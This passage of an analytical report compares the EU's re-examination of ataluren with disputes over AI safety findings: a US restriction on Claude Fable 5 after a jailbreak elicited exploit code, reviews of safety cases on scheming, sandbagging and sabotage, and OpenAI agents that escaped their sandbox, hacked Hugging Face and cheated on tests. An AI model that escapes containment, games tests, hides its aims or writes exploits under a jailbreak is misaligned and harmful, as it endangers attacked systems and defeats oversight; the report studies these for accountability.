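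PTC also had evidence from patient registries. Boys in a registry of ataluren users lost the ability to walk about 3.5 years later than boys in an older registry who had not taken it. Better care may explain some of the difference, because the ataluren users were followed from 2015 to 2022 and the others from 2006 to 2016. The committee also doubted that PTC's analysis had dealt properly with differences in steroid treatment, and the boys in the two registries had different kinds of mutation. The committee concluded that the comparison could not outweigh two failed trials.

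The committee gave four opinions on whether to renew the authorisation, all of them negative:

| Date | Why the committee considered the case | What was new |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | The authorisation was due for renewal | Results of study 041 |
| January 2024 | PTC requested a re-examination | Advice from neurologists and patient representatives |
| June 2024 | The Commission sent the case back | A new expert group, three publications and reports on individual patients |
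| October 2024 | PTC requested another re-examination | Further analyses of the registry data |

PTC said in an announcement, relayed by the patient group Action Duchenne, that the Commission had decided not to adopt the January opinion. The Commission asked the committee whether the data were comprehensive enough for a conclusion, and whether additional evidence from everyday treatment would change it. One of the three new publications combined the results of trials the committee had already seen, another surveyed 12 clinicians, and the third described a new registry for rare neuromuscular disorders. EMA (2024) reports that the committee found nothing in them to confirm that ataluren worked.

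Because of the Court's ruling on conflicts of interest, EMA had also returned the case to an earlier stage so that a new neurology group could advise on it. The June opinion therefore counted as a first opinion, and PTC could ask for it to be re-examined too.

Parents and doctors objected to losing the drug. After the October opinion, MedPath published a complaint that the decision went against the wishes of physicians, patients and families across Europe. Parents of boys with Duchenne had already spoken directly to the committee several times, according to EMA's *Translarna*, and patients' organisations and treating doctors had submitted written evidence.

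The families' best argument is about the standard of proof. The committee found that the benefits of ataluren were unconfirmed, which is different from finding that the drug does nothing. The probability EMA reports for study 041 implies a 95 per cent confidence interval from roughly 9 metres worse to 26 metres better, so the trial could have missed a modest benefit. A parent might reasonably want to keep a drug with a small chance of helping when the disease is fatal and there are few alternatives. However, PTC had already had ten years and two trials to confirm that its drug worked, and laboratory studies found only a very small effect on dystrophin. The committee seems to have read the evidence correctly, but it could not determine from that evidence how much uncertainty patients with a fatal disease should be allowed to accept.

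The four opinions should not count as four independent findings. The expert advisers changed, but the same committee voted each time, and the most important evidence always came from the same two trials. An undetected flaw in study 041 would have affected all four opinions.

The delay affected patients' access to both medicines. Lecanemab stayed off the market during its re-examination because it had never been authorised, whereas ataluren stayed on sale because its existing authorisation remained valid. The Commission ended that authorisation in March 2025, 18 months after the committee's first negative opinion.

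### How often the committee reverses itself

Pink Sheet's *Zero Success For Companies Appealing Negative CHMP Opinions In EU Last Year* reports on a year in which the committee gave six negative opinions on new medicines and completed five re-examinations, all of which failed. Five cases are too few to show much about how rare reversals are. If each company had a one in four chance of winning, all five would still lose about a quarter of the time.

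Pennings and colleagues, who work for a regulatory consultancy, studied a longer period, from 2021 to 2025. They found 16 new medicines that the committee refused, excluding generics and some other types of application. Twelve of the companies requested a re-examination. Five of them withdrew, and the other seven received a second refusal. These figures don't show how often re-examination reverses a refusal, because the study included only medicines that ultimately failed. Lecanemab was left out because its re-examination succeeded.

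EMA's committee gave 104 positive opinions and seven negative ones in 2025. One of the seven, on a transplant medicine called Rezurock, became positive after re-examination in January 2026. EMA's annual figures do not show how many of the other six companies asked for a re-examination, so a reversal rate cannot be calculated from them. Nobody appears to have published an overall rate, which would require counting every request, including those that companies later withdrew. Since January 2023, EMA has made that count easier by publishing monthly numbers of applications withdrawn after a first opinion.

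Even complete data on reversals would not show how often the committee's first opinions were wrong. The committee might reverse an opinion that was correct at the time because the company has since narrowed its request. It might also confirm a mistaken opinion because mostly the same people are looking at the same data. Of the 16 refusals that Pennings and colleagues studied, 13 involved problems with clinical trial design. A new rapporteur can't repair a badly designed trial, so a company in this position will probably lose again even if its medicine works.

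The reversal rate also depends on which companies reach re-examination. Many withdraw their applications earlier. *Critical analysis of withdrawn drug applications in marketing authorization procedures* covers 330 applications that companies withdrew between 2006 and 2024. In 288 of them, the committee was not convinced that the benefits outweighed the risks. If more companies with weak cases withdrew early, the reversal rate among the rest would probably rise, even if the committee's accuracy stayed the same.

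### Only the company can ask

Regulation 726/2004 gives only the applicant the right to a re-examination. Patients, doctors and independent scientists can send the committee evidence, as they did for lecanemab and ataluren, but they cannot make it re-examine an opinion. In the United States, by contrast, a psychiatrist and a consumer lawyer forced a review of aspartame after the FDA had approved it.

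The procedure can therefore correct a wrongful refusal but not a wrongful approval. The companies that received the 104 positive opinions of 2025 had no reason to challenge them, and a scientist who thought one of those medicines was dangerous could not request a re-examination. The Commission can ask the committee to reconsider its opinion before a medicine is authorised, as it did with lecanemab. After authorisation, critics depend on EMA's safety monitoring, which can lead to a suspension, as it did for rosiglitazone ten years after the drug reached the European market.

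## Claude Fable 5: a disputed government finding on an AI model

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department restricted Claude Fable 5, an AI model that Anthropic had released three days earlier. Officials believed that users could get past its safeguards and get help with cyberattacks. Anthropic said the officials were overreacting to a minor flaw. The two sides negotiated in private for two and a half weeks, Anthropic changed the safeguards, and the department lifted the restrictions on 30 June. The dispute ended much sooner than even a re-examination at the European Medicines Agency, but outsiders learned far less about whether the first decision had been right.

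### From release to return

Fable 5 is one of two versions of the same underlying model. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. The other version, Claude Mythos 5, had fewer safeguards and went only to a few trusted organisations, which used it to defend software as part of a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic says that only the most skilled human experts can match Mythos 5 at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, which are software flaws that an attacker could use.

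Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, tested Fable 5 after its release. Its researchers found a jailbreak, a way of prompting an AI model to do what its safeguards should block. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned the problem to White House officials during a call about something else, and they sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent he was worried about the cyber capabilities of all the most capable AI models, not only Anthropic's. *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) gives a different account from a person familiar with Amazon's discussions, who said the administration had asked Amazon for feedback.

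The next day, officials tried to persuade Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily. He joined three calls and argued that the jailbreak was too specific to be dangerous. A source familiar with Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that the company had a 90-minute deadline and no earlier warning that the government saw a national security threat. An official quoted in IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* called the order "a last resort after begging them for hours". Anthropic received the order at 5:21 p.m. Washington time, in a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, and had taken both models offline by 10 p.m.

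Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend. The talks stalled on 16 June but soon resumed. On 26 June, Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of US companies and federal agencies. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) puts their number at more than 100. On 30 June, the department removed the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

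### Why an order about foreigners shut out everyone

Lutnick restricted the models without banning them outright. Until further notice, Anthropic needed a licence to send them abroad or release them "to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to the text in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). US export rules treat releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country, which lawyers call a "deemed export". The order therefore covered foreigners living in the United States, including those employed by Anthropic.

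Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone, though US citizens could in theory have kept using Fable 5. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic said it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Many requests also reach a model through other companies' software, and Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned that those companies might need their own controls. The officials probably did not mind the full shutdown much, since they had spent the day asking for Fable 5 to be taken off the market.

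The order's legal basis was uncertain. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, Lutnick cited a regulation on military-intelligence uses by particular countries, including Russia and China, but he restricted foreigners of every nationality. It is also unclear whether using a model counts as receiving its technology, because users see only its answers, not its weights (the numbers that make it work). The department could reply that a foreign laboratory can train its own model on enough of those answers. A customer sued on 23 June. The main question in such a lawsuit is whether Lutnick had the authority to issue the order, and a court could answer it without deciding whether Fable 5 was safe.

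### What the government said and left unexplained

Lutnick did not explain in his letter why the restrictions were necessary. Officials later gave several reasons, mostly to reporters and on social media.

David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote that a trusted partner of both sides had found a jailbreak, and that Amodei had refused to fix it or withdraw the model (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*). Another official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the problem (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). A White House official told Cai and Haslett that the administration had checked Amazon's findings with the National Security Agency (NSA) and felt it had "proof".

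The government may have had a second concern. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites one unnamed person who said officials suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said the White House had never raised this with the company. Herrera and Nolan also relay a *Washington Post* report that the NSA was pushing for export controls before Fable 5 came out. The administration had approved a list of 111 organisations for access to an earlier Mythos model. Anthropic added about 50 more, and officials suspected one of them, a South Korean telecommunications firm, of ties to China. If concern about Chinese access was part of the reason for the order, Anthropic could not have resolved it by showing that the jailbreak was harmless.

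In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, answered questions from a House committee. According to S&P Global (2026), he said that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on "our evaluation of the risks". When members asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said that this was the job of the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models. He also said that other departments had not reviewed the order and had not needed to.

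### Could weaker models do the same?

Anthropic first replied on the night of the order, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It said that the government had provided only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which unlocks a specific behaviour, and that no tester had found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of them. Anthropic had seen a report that it believed was the basis for the order. Anthropic described the vulnerabilities in the demonstration as minor and already known, and said that other public models could find them without a jailbreak.

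On 30 June Anthropic gave more detail. Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify a number of vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic then tried the same problems on other models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic said that every model it tested had also produced the same exploit demonstration, and it named eight, some of them much weaker than Fable 5. It concluded that the jailbreak had not exposed any ability unique to Mythos-class models.

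This account relies on Anthropic's own statements. The company named the models but not the vulnerabilities, and it did not disclose the prompts or the number of attempts, so outsiders cannot repeat the tests. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* agreed that the jailbreak was "minor" at most, but acknowledged that this judgement was based on very limited knowledge.

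Even if Anthropic reported the results accurately, they only partly address the government's main worry. Anthropic judged the jailbreak by what it had produced, while officials seem to have been concerned with what Fable 5 could produce if somebody used the jailbreak on a harder target. If Amazon's researchers happened to try it on simple flaws, weaker models would match the results however powerful Fable 5 was.

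A better test would start with vulnerabilities that Mythos 5 can find and GPT-5.5 cannot, and count how many of them Fable 5 reveals under the jailbreak. A count near zero would support Anthropic, and a high count would support the government. Anthropic's account does not include such a test.

The single exploit is also awkward for Anthropic. The company sets Fable 5's safeguards to refuse many requests that are probably harmless, so that someone who gets slightly past them still obtains nothing dangerous. Anthropic said that Amazon's jailbreak fell within this "safety margin" and involved only routine defensive work. But in a post after Fable 5's return, it listed exploit development among the high-risk activities it wants the safeguards to block, and said that it blocks the automatic generation of exploits. By that description, the safeguards failed to block something they were meant to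 block. The comparison tests suggest that this failure gave attackers little they couldn't get elsewhere, which is a good reply to the charge that the jailbreak was dangerous, but it doesn't show that the safeguards worked as intended.

### The new classifier and its cost

Anthropic fixed the reported problem by training a new classifier, a smaller AI system that monitors a conversation and blocks requests or answers that look harmful. Anthropic says the new classifier blocks the technique described in Amazon's report in over 99 per cent of cases. When it blocks a request, it notifies the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8, a less capable model.

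The figure is less reassuring than it sounds because it applies to only one technique, and an attacker would try others. An attacker can also try repeatedly. If one attempt in a hundred got through and each attempt were independent, a person who tried 100 times would have a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Anthropic responds that the few replies that get through are not detailed enough to help an attacker, and that it also monitors for misuse. Nobody outside the talks can check whether the replies are as limited as Anthropic says.

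Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but it did not say how much more often. Without that number, it is impossible to tell whether the fix was worth making, because a classifier could stop the jailbreak in 100 per cent of cases by blocking every request that mentioned software.

Anthropic also wrote that CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and "agree that they are extraordinarily strong". This is Anthropic's summary of what government scientists concluded, in a post announcing that its product was back on sale. Lutnick was vaguer in his public statement, writing that his team had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", as quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic says Trump administration lifted restrictions*. If Anthropic's summary is accurate, CAISI's researchers considered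 the old safeguards extraordinarily strong, even though the department had treated them as inadequate on 12 June. CAISI may have thought them strong overall but still in need of one repair, or its scientists may never have shared the officials' alarm.

### A re-examination by the two parties

Most of the people who re-examined the finding had already been arguing about it. Anthropic says it reviewed the evidence with the government and with partners including Amazon, which had reported the jailbreak and had at least $13 billion invested in Anthropic. *Уряд США та Anthropic розробляють єдині стандарти безпеки АІ*, a Ukrainian article in Компьютерное Обозрение that recounts Politico's reporting, lists the participants in emergency calls as Lutnick, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, Anthropic's co-founder Tom Brown and its head of public policy, Sarah Heck. CAISI's researchers had technical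 expertise, but they worked for Lutnick's department, and Kessler had said their centre was where the department assesses risk. Outside scientists had judged the dispute over aspartame, but none judged this one.

Nobody published the standard that Fable 5 had to meet. According to press accounts that Herrera and Nolan cite, officials at first insisted on safeguards that nobody could bypass. Many security experts think this is impossible with current methods, and Anthropic had said so when it released the model. The department must have accepted less, because a 99 per cent block on one technique falls well short of that demand. In his letter of 26 June about Mythos 5, Lutnick said that the department had evaluated "diversion risks" and that appropriate safeguards were in place. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), which quotes the letter, reported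 that it was unclear how Anthropic had met the original concerns. Later reviews may be no easier to follow, because the voluntary framework for testing new models that the government finalised in August was still confidential in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

Mythos 5 became available again before Fable 5, although it has fewer safeguards. The department seems to have controlled the risk by choosing who could use the model. In his letter, Lutnick dropped the licence requirement for listed organisations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's foreign employees. He reserved the right to change the list at any time and to adjust the licence requirements if circumstances changed.

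The department lifted the controls without saying that its finding had been wrong. By then Anthropic had changed the product and promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable models, report significant jailbreaks quickly, and set aside staff and computing power for joint research. As with lecanemab, officials accepted something different from what they had rejected, so their acceptance does not show that the rejection was a mistake. The public record does not show whether the new classifier removed a real danger, or whether the danger was slight all along and the classifier and promises gave both sides a way to end the dispute.

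### The case for acting quickly

Anthropic had said that Mythos-class models were too dangerous for general release. It could justify selling Fable 5 only because of the safeguards, so a report that somebody had bypassed them called the release into question. The warning was more credible because it came from a company that stood to lose money if Anthropic did badly. Anthropic said it had deployed Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people, and officials could not undo a serious cyberattack by restricting the model afterwards. If they had waited for a full investigation and the jailbreak had turned out to be serious, attackers could have been using it in the meantime.

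Keeping the technique secret was also reasonable, since publishing it would have helped people copy it. But officials could have said how serious a jailbreak must be to justify a withdrawal without revealing anything about this one.

Anthropic's strongest point is that a narrow jailbreak was expected. The company had said at launch that people would find some, and every other developer's models have them too. It argued that withdrawing a model for this reason would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if the government applied the same rule to every developer. The order also took Mythos 5 away from organisations using it to find and fix flaws in their own software, although the reported jailbreak concerned Fable 5's safeguards.

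A short suspension was defensible if officials sincerely thought the jailbreak might expose the model's full abilities. It became harder to defend each day that officials did not explain what they had found. Anthropic's engineers needed the evidence to confirm or fix the problem, but the company says they began with a conversation and a report they had to guess was the right one.

### The charge of unequal treatment

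The government restricted Fable 5 but left on the market other models that, according to Anthropic, could do the same things. An official said that those models did not exceed Mythos's level of capability, and that any future model crossing that threshold would have to go through the government before release. This rule is coherent, because it treats a jailbreak as more serious when the model is more powerful. But the official gave it to a reporter after the order, and nobody has published the threshold.

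The rule also leaves out how good each model's safeguards are. The research nonprofit FAR.AI announced in *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) that its July tests found no universal jailbreaks in the redeployed Fable 5 but hundreds in models from two rival companies.

Anthropic was already in conflict with the administration. The Defense Department wanted a contract that let it use Anthropic's models for "any lawful purpose", and Anthropic insisted on exceptions for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. When the talks failed, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's models. The Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply chain risk in March, according to The Indian Express' *Why US has barred foreigners from accessing Anthropic's Mythos and Fable*. A federal judge blocked these measures and called them "Orwellian", and the government was appealing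 when Fable 5 returned.

Sacks denied that the order had anything to do with the Pentagon dispute. Dean Ball, a former adviser to the administration, said he could not tell whether it was "lawfare" against one company or extreme caution about national security. The sequence of events gives Sacks some support, because the order followed a specific warning and Amodei's refusal to withdraw the model. OpenAI also had to submit a model to government reviews, which it complained were unsustainable. But officials might have given a company they trusted a few more days. Without a published standard, neither Anthropic nor the officials could prove whether the company had been singled out.

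### A scale for the severity of jailbreaks

The Ukrainian account of the talks reports that both sides agreed the government had no clear tools for assessing an incident like this one. Anthropic proposed a scale for the purpose, which it drafted with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. An assessor scores a jailbreak on four criteria:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available, including other AI models.
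- Breadth is the number of different targets or kinds of attack for which the same technique works.
- Ease of weaponisation is how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could find or obtain the technique.

The scores add up to a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) level from CJS-0 to CJS-4. Each level is several times more serious than the one below. An assessor may raise the result if it seems too low for the danger, but may not lower it. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak gets a CJS-0, whatever its other features.

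On Anthropic's account of its tests, Amazon's jailbreak would probably have been a CJS-0. To dispute that, officials would have had to name something an attacker could do with the jailbroken Fable 5 but not with GPT-5.5. Engineers can test a claim like that in days. Whether the jailbreak was "narrow" would have been a separate question about breadth, which engineers could answer by trying the technique on other targets. An agreed scale would not have settled who does the scoring or which level justifies taking a model off the market. With one, the parties might at least have been able to tell on 12 June whether they disagreed about the facts or about how much risk to accept.

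Anthropic had an interest in how the scale came out, because its defence of Fable 5 relied on the criterion that can end the scoring. Measuring jailbreaks against available tools also means that their severity can fall over time. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a vulnerability that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that revealed it then would have been severe, but one that reveals it today scores zero because every scanner can find it. By the same logic, if one developer releases a powerful model with weak safeguards, similar jailbreaks of other developers' models score as less severe. The scores accurately measure what each jailbreak adds, but they give developers less reason to fix jailbreaks of their own models.

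Anthropic also opened a channel for researchers to report cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* describes it as more transparent than most, because researchers need not sign a confidentiality agreement and may publish once they agree on the timing with Anthropic. The channel does not pay researchers or cover other dangers, such as help with biological weapons.

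By November 2026, the work on a common scale had moved to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* describes version 1.0 of the Forum's Jailbreak Rating Framework, which keeps four similar criteria, scores each from zero to three and again gives capability gain the most weight. A three for capability gain means the jailbroken model can do roughly what it could with no safeguards. Assessors would therefore have to compare a jailbroken Fable 5 with weaker models and also with something like Mythos 5, a comparison missing from the tests Anthropic published in June. The Forum invited comments until 21 December and advised against relying on the ratings in the meantime.

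## Outside reviews of AI developers' own safety findings

The US government made the finding against Claude Fable 5, but most safety findings about AI models come from their developers, which test their own models, apply their own safety policies and decide whether to release them. Outsiders who doubt a decision usually depend on the developer to invite them in or publish enough to work from. In 2026, one team reviewed a safety argument that Google DeepMind had published, and METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, reviewed one from Anthropic with access to confidential material. A small group also investigated at OpenAI after its AI agents broke into another company.

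### Checking the assessment or testing the claim again

The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) distinguishes confirmatory reviews from robustness assessments. In a confirmatory review, outsiders check the developer's own assessment. They may rerun its tests, ask whether the tests measure the right thing, or examine the reasoning that led from the results to the decision. In a robustness assessment, outsiders test the same claim with their own methods, such as trying to bypass the model's safeguards.

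A developer might claim that its model cannot help anyone make a biological weapon because it did badly on 200 questions about laboratory work. A reviewer who reran the questions might find a scoring error, but rerunning them would not reveal whether they left out the step at which most real attackers fail. A biologist who wrote tasks from scratch would be more likely to notice such an omission.

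The Forum suggests that confirmation may be enough for a model far below any dangerous level of capability, while a model near or above such a level may benefit from both kinds of review. The Forum is an industry body, so it describes what its members do or are considering rather than what they are required to do.

### DeepMind's argument that Gemini could not scheme

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In 2025, Google DeepMind argued in a published safety case that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means pursuing hidden aims against its developers.

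DeepMind claimed that a scheming model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and situational awareness, an understanding of its own circumstances, such as who is monitoring it. It then tested Gemini for both and concluded that the model did not have both. The argument requires the model to lack only one of the two, so it could still hold if one set of tests was wrong. However, a model that deliberately did badly on tests, which researchers call sandbagging, could invalidate both sets of results.

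*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes how six people with backgrounds in safety engineering, AI governance, machine learning and AI evaluation reviewed the safety case. Each spent about a day a week on it for three months, working from public documents. DeepMind clarified its main claim before they started and had a chance to comment on their draft near the end. The reviewers ran no tests on Gemini, so this was a confirmatory review.

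The team used a method from safety engineering called Assurance 2.0, under which an argument succeeds only if no credible doubt remains that could change its conclusion. Each member first read the safety case alone and listed concerns. The group then made its own list of ways the model could cause severe harm. Two members each took one branch of the argument, looked for faults in every step, and criticised each other's work. Finally, the team wrote three "counter-cases", organised arguments that the safety case fails. The reviewers set out to show that the system was unsafe, because people who build a safety case tend to look for evidence that supports it.

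The outside reviewers found that DeepMind had left important terms in its safety case unclear. It had not defined "severe harm", so they set their own threshold of losses above $1 billion, at least 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties. It had not said whether the "model" included tools and long-term memory. It limited the case to "internal deployment", which could mean a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. It also had not said what would make the case expire, even though developers are working to increase situational awareness because it makes AI products more useful.

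Their most substantial objection was to the claim that a model would need top human-level stealth to do severe harm. DeepMind reasoned that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled employees from doing such harm, but it offered no worked examples. Barrett and colleagues gave two counterexamples in which nobody needed to hide anything. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers. In 2012, a software error cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 45 minutes.

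The Knight Capital and CrowdStrike incidents are good examples, but they prove less than the reviewers suggest. Both were accidents, whereas a saboteur would also have to find a damaging change and get it past colleagues without revealing the intent. Knight Capital's loss was also less than half the reviewers' threshold for severe harm. But CrowdStrike's outage exceeded that threshold, and one example is enough to refute a claim that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm.

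The reviewers also judged DeepMind's test results to be moderate evidence that Gemini lacked top human-level stealth on the tasks DeepMind had designed, but only weak evidence that it lacked such stealth in real use. They judged the evidence on situational awareness the same way. DeepMind had not ruled out sandbagging, and the stealth tests were less independent of one another than a reader might assume from their number.

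How serious these criticisms are depends partly on how DeepMind used the safety case. The reviewers judged it by the standard for a deployment decision, but they could not tell whether DeepMind had relied on it for one or had published it as exploratory research. A research paper can reasonably omit a full hazard analysis, but the weak premise about stealth is a problem either way. The review shows that DeepMind had not ruled out scheming by Gemini, which is not evidence that Gemini could scheme. The review appeared in April 2026, ten months after the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, too late to influence the model's release.

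For future reviews, Barrett and colleagues recommend that the developer first state which decision the safety case supports, what harm it covers, how people will use the system and how long the case remains valid. Reviewers should then analyse the risks themselves, first alone and then as a group, before they read the developer's analysis, so that the developer's assumptions do not influence them. They should then compare the two analyses and investigate the differences. The team also recommends several rounds of exchange with the developer. This would have let the team send DeepMind's case back early and ask for the missing definitions, instead of taking weeks to fill the gaps itself.

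### METR agrees with Anthropic, for partly different reasons

Anthropic gave its reviewers much more material. In February 2026, it sent METR a report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6. Sabotage here means an action that a model takes on its own, such as corrupting its successor's training data, that contributes significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic considered eight ways this might happen and concluded that the overall risk was "very low but not negligible".

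METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) agrees with that conclusion. The reviewers saw a draft of Anthropic's internal review and the full report, including five passages that Anthropic withheld from the public. Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions. METR also drew on its own tests of the model, which it had not designed for this review. The review took about three weeks, while the model was already on sale.

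On five of the eight routes to sabotage, METR agreed that the model added little risk, and on the other three it mostly agreed. It was less satisfied with the four general claims underneath:

| Anthropic's claim about Opus 4.6 | METR's view of the reasoning | Did METR agree? |
|---|---|---|
| Its training was unlikely to give it dangerous, coherent goals | Sufficient | Yes |
| Anthropic's assessment found no evidence of such goals | Sufficient | Yes |
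| It was very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the assessment | Significant issues | Uncertain |
| Its limited ability to plan and to reason in secret makes ambitious harm very difficult under monitoring | Significant issues | Yes |

The third claim matters most because finding nothing is reassuring only if the search was likely to find a problem if there was one, as with NASA's search of Toyota's software. METR thought Opus 4.6 might recognise Anthropic's artificial scenarios as tests and behave better in them. METR also listed misbehaviour that the assessment had missed, including frequent cheating on its own software tasks, and suspected that there was more.

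The reviewers were also unimpressed by how Anthropic had estimated the upper limit of the model's abilities. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey in which none of 16 employees thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given better supporting tools. Five of the 16 had originally said this was likely or already possible, but changed their answers after Anthropic followed up. METR could not tell how much pressure they had felt. It raised similar doubts about staff surveys in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which covers another Anthropic report.

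METR also recommended that Anthropic monitor closer to 100 per cent of its staff's use of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic was monitoring about 10 per cent. If the monitored sessions were a random tenth of the total, a model that misbehaved in ten separate sessions would have about a 35 per cent chance that none of the ten was monitored.

Despite these faults, METR agreed with Anthropic, partly because of evidence from outside the report. It said it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. Those weeks of use are useful evidence against crude misbehaviour, but they would reveal little about sabotage whose effects appear only later, for example in a successor model.

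Anthropic revised its report after seeing the first draft of METR's review, and METR then withdrew two significant criticisms and six minor ones. An earlier exchange produced a more important correction. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic first said that its training had put negligible pressure on how earlier models wrote out their reasoning. Such pressure matters because a model that learns to make its reasoning look innocent is harder to monitor. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. METR got this correction without running any tests, by asking a precise question of people who could look up the answer.

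Under a confidentiality agreement, Anthropic could remove sensitive information from the 2026 review, and it also had a general right to veto the whole document. It used neither power to change a conclusion, though METR rephrased one minor point that revealed too much about the model's training. METR says it wants future agreements without a veto. An unused veto can still distort the public record, because readers never see the reviews that a company blocks. Anthropic had let METR say publicly that it was doing this review, so people would at least have noticed if nothing had appeared.

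### The investigators inside OpenAI

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity problems escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI invited two staff members from METR and a researcher from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, to investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the terms of the investigation and its findings.

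OpenAI set the period under investigation, 26 June to 13 July, and the parties agreed on seven questions. These covered which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and why, whether they cooperated, whether they concealed their actions, and whether the test itself had encouraged them. OpenAI had asked for the last question. The investigators could not examine how training had produced the behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern, how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or whether its planned fixes would help. Shortly before, METR had argued for investigations that trace the causes in training and judge the planned fixes. The Decoder reports that such investigations could take weeks or months; these investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises.

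They were originally going to have two. For the first visits, OpenAI gave them about 285 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, which it had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. After the investigators pointed out that this selection was incomplete, OpenAI invited them back twice and supplied a broader set, bringing the total to about 1,300. To check the set's coverage, they took 100 random messages that agents had exchanged and searched the transcripts for the agent that wrote each one. They estimated that their transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95 per cent of the relevant message traffic. OpenAI had supplied both the messages and the transcripts, but to hide transcripts it would have had to remove the matching messages too. Thomas Marciniak had wanted more assurance of this kind about the files that GSK sent to Duke.

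The investigators spoke to nine OpenAI researchers but could not question the main model involved, an internal prototype that OpenAI had locked away after the incident. Their biggest difficulty was the amount of material. Many transcripts were too long for people to read in full, so the investigators had AI agents analyse them and checked samples by hand. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had also powered about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack. METR found that this model often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, and in one case failed to say clearly that an action was malicious. METR saw no sign that the model lied, but was not confident that its staff would have noticed. Using another developer's model would have reduced the risk of shared blind spots, but that model would also have made mistakes.

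OpenAI published its own account on the same day, 26 August. The two accounts agree on several points, including that an internal prototype was mainly responsible and that impossible test problems encouraged the agents to cheat. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the investigators got their data from OpenAI, and OpenAI drew on their work in writing its report. The investigators had not seen OpenAI's report before publication and did not set out to check it.

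According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, the investigators found that the agents could already produce the test answers and were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked, so that they could make those answers look legitimate. This corrected the media's frequent description of the attack as an attempt to cheat on the test. The investigators also described the agents' instructions in general terms, while OpenAI's report left out the prompt.

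Forlini reports that OpenAI did not know its agents had breached Hugging Face until about a week afterwards, because its monitoring had failed to alert the researchers running the test. This finding, the most embarrassing for OpenAI, came from the company itself. The investigators neither confirmed nor disputed it, because monitoring was outside their seven questions. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that the company engaged CrowdStrike and other advisers to validate its key findings, but CrowdStrike was working for OpenAI.

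### A proposal for regular audits

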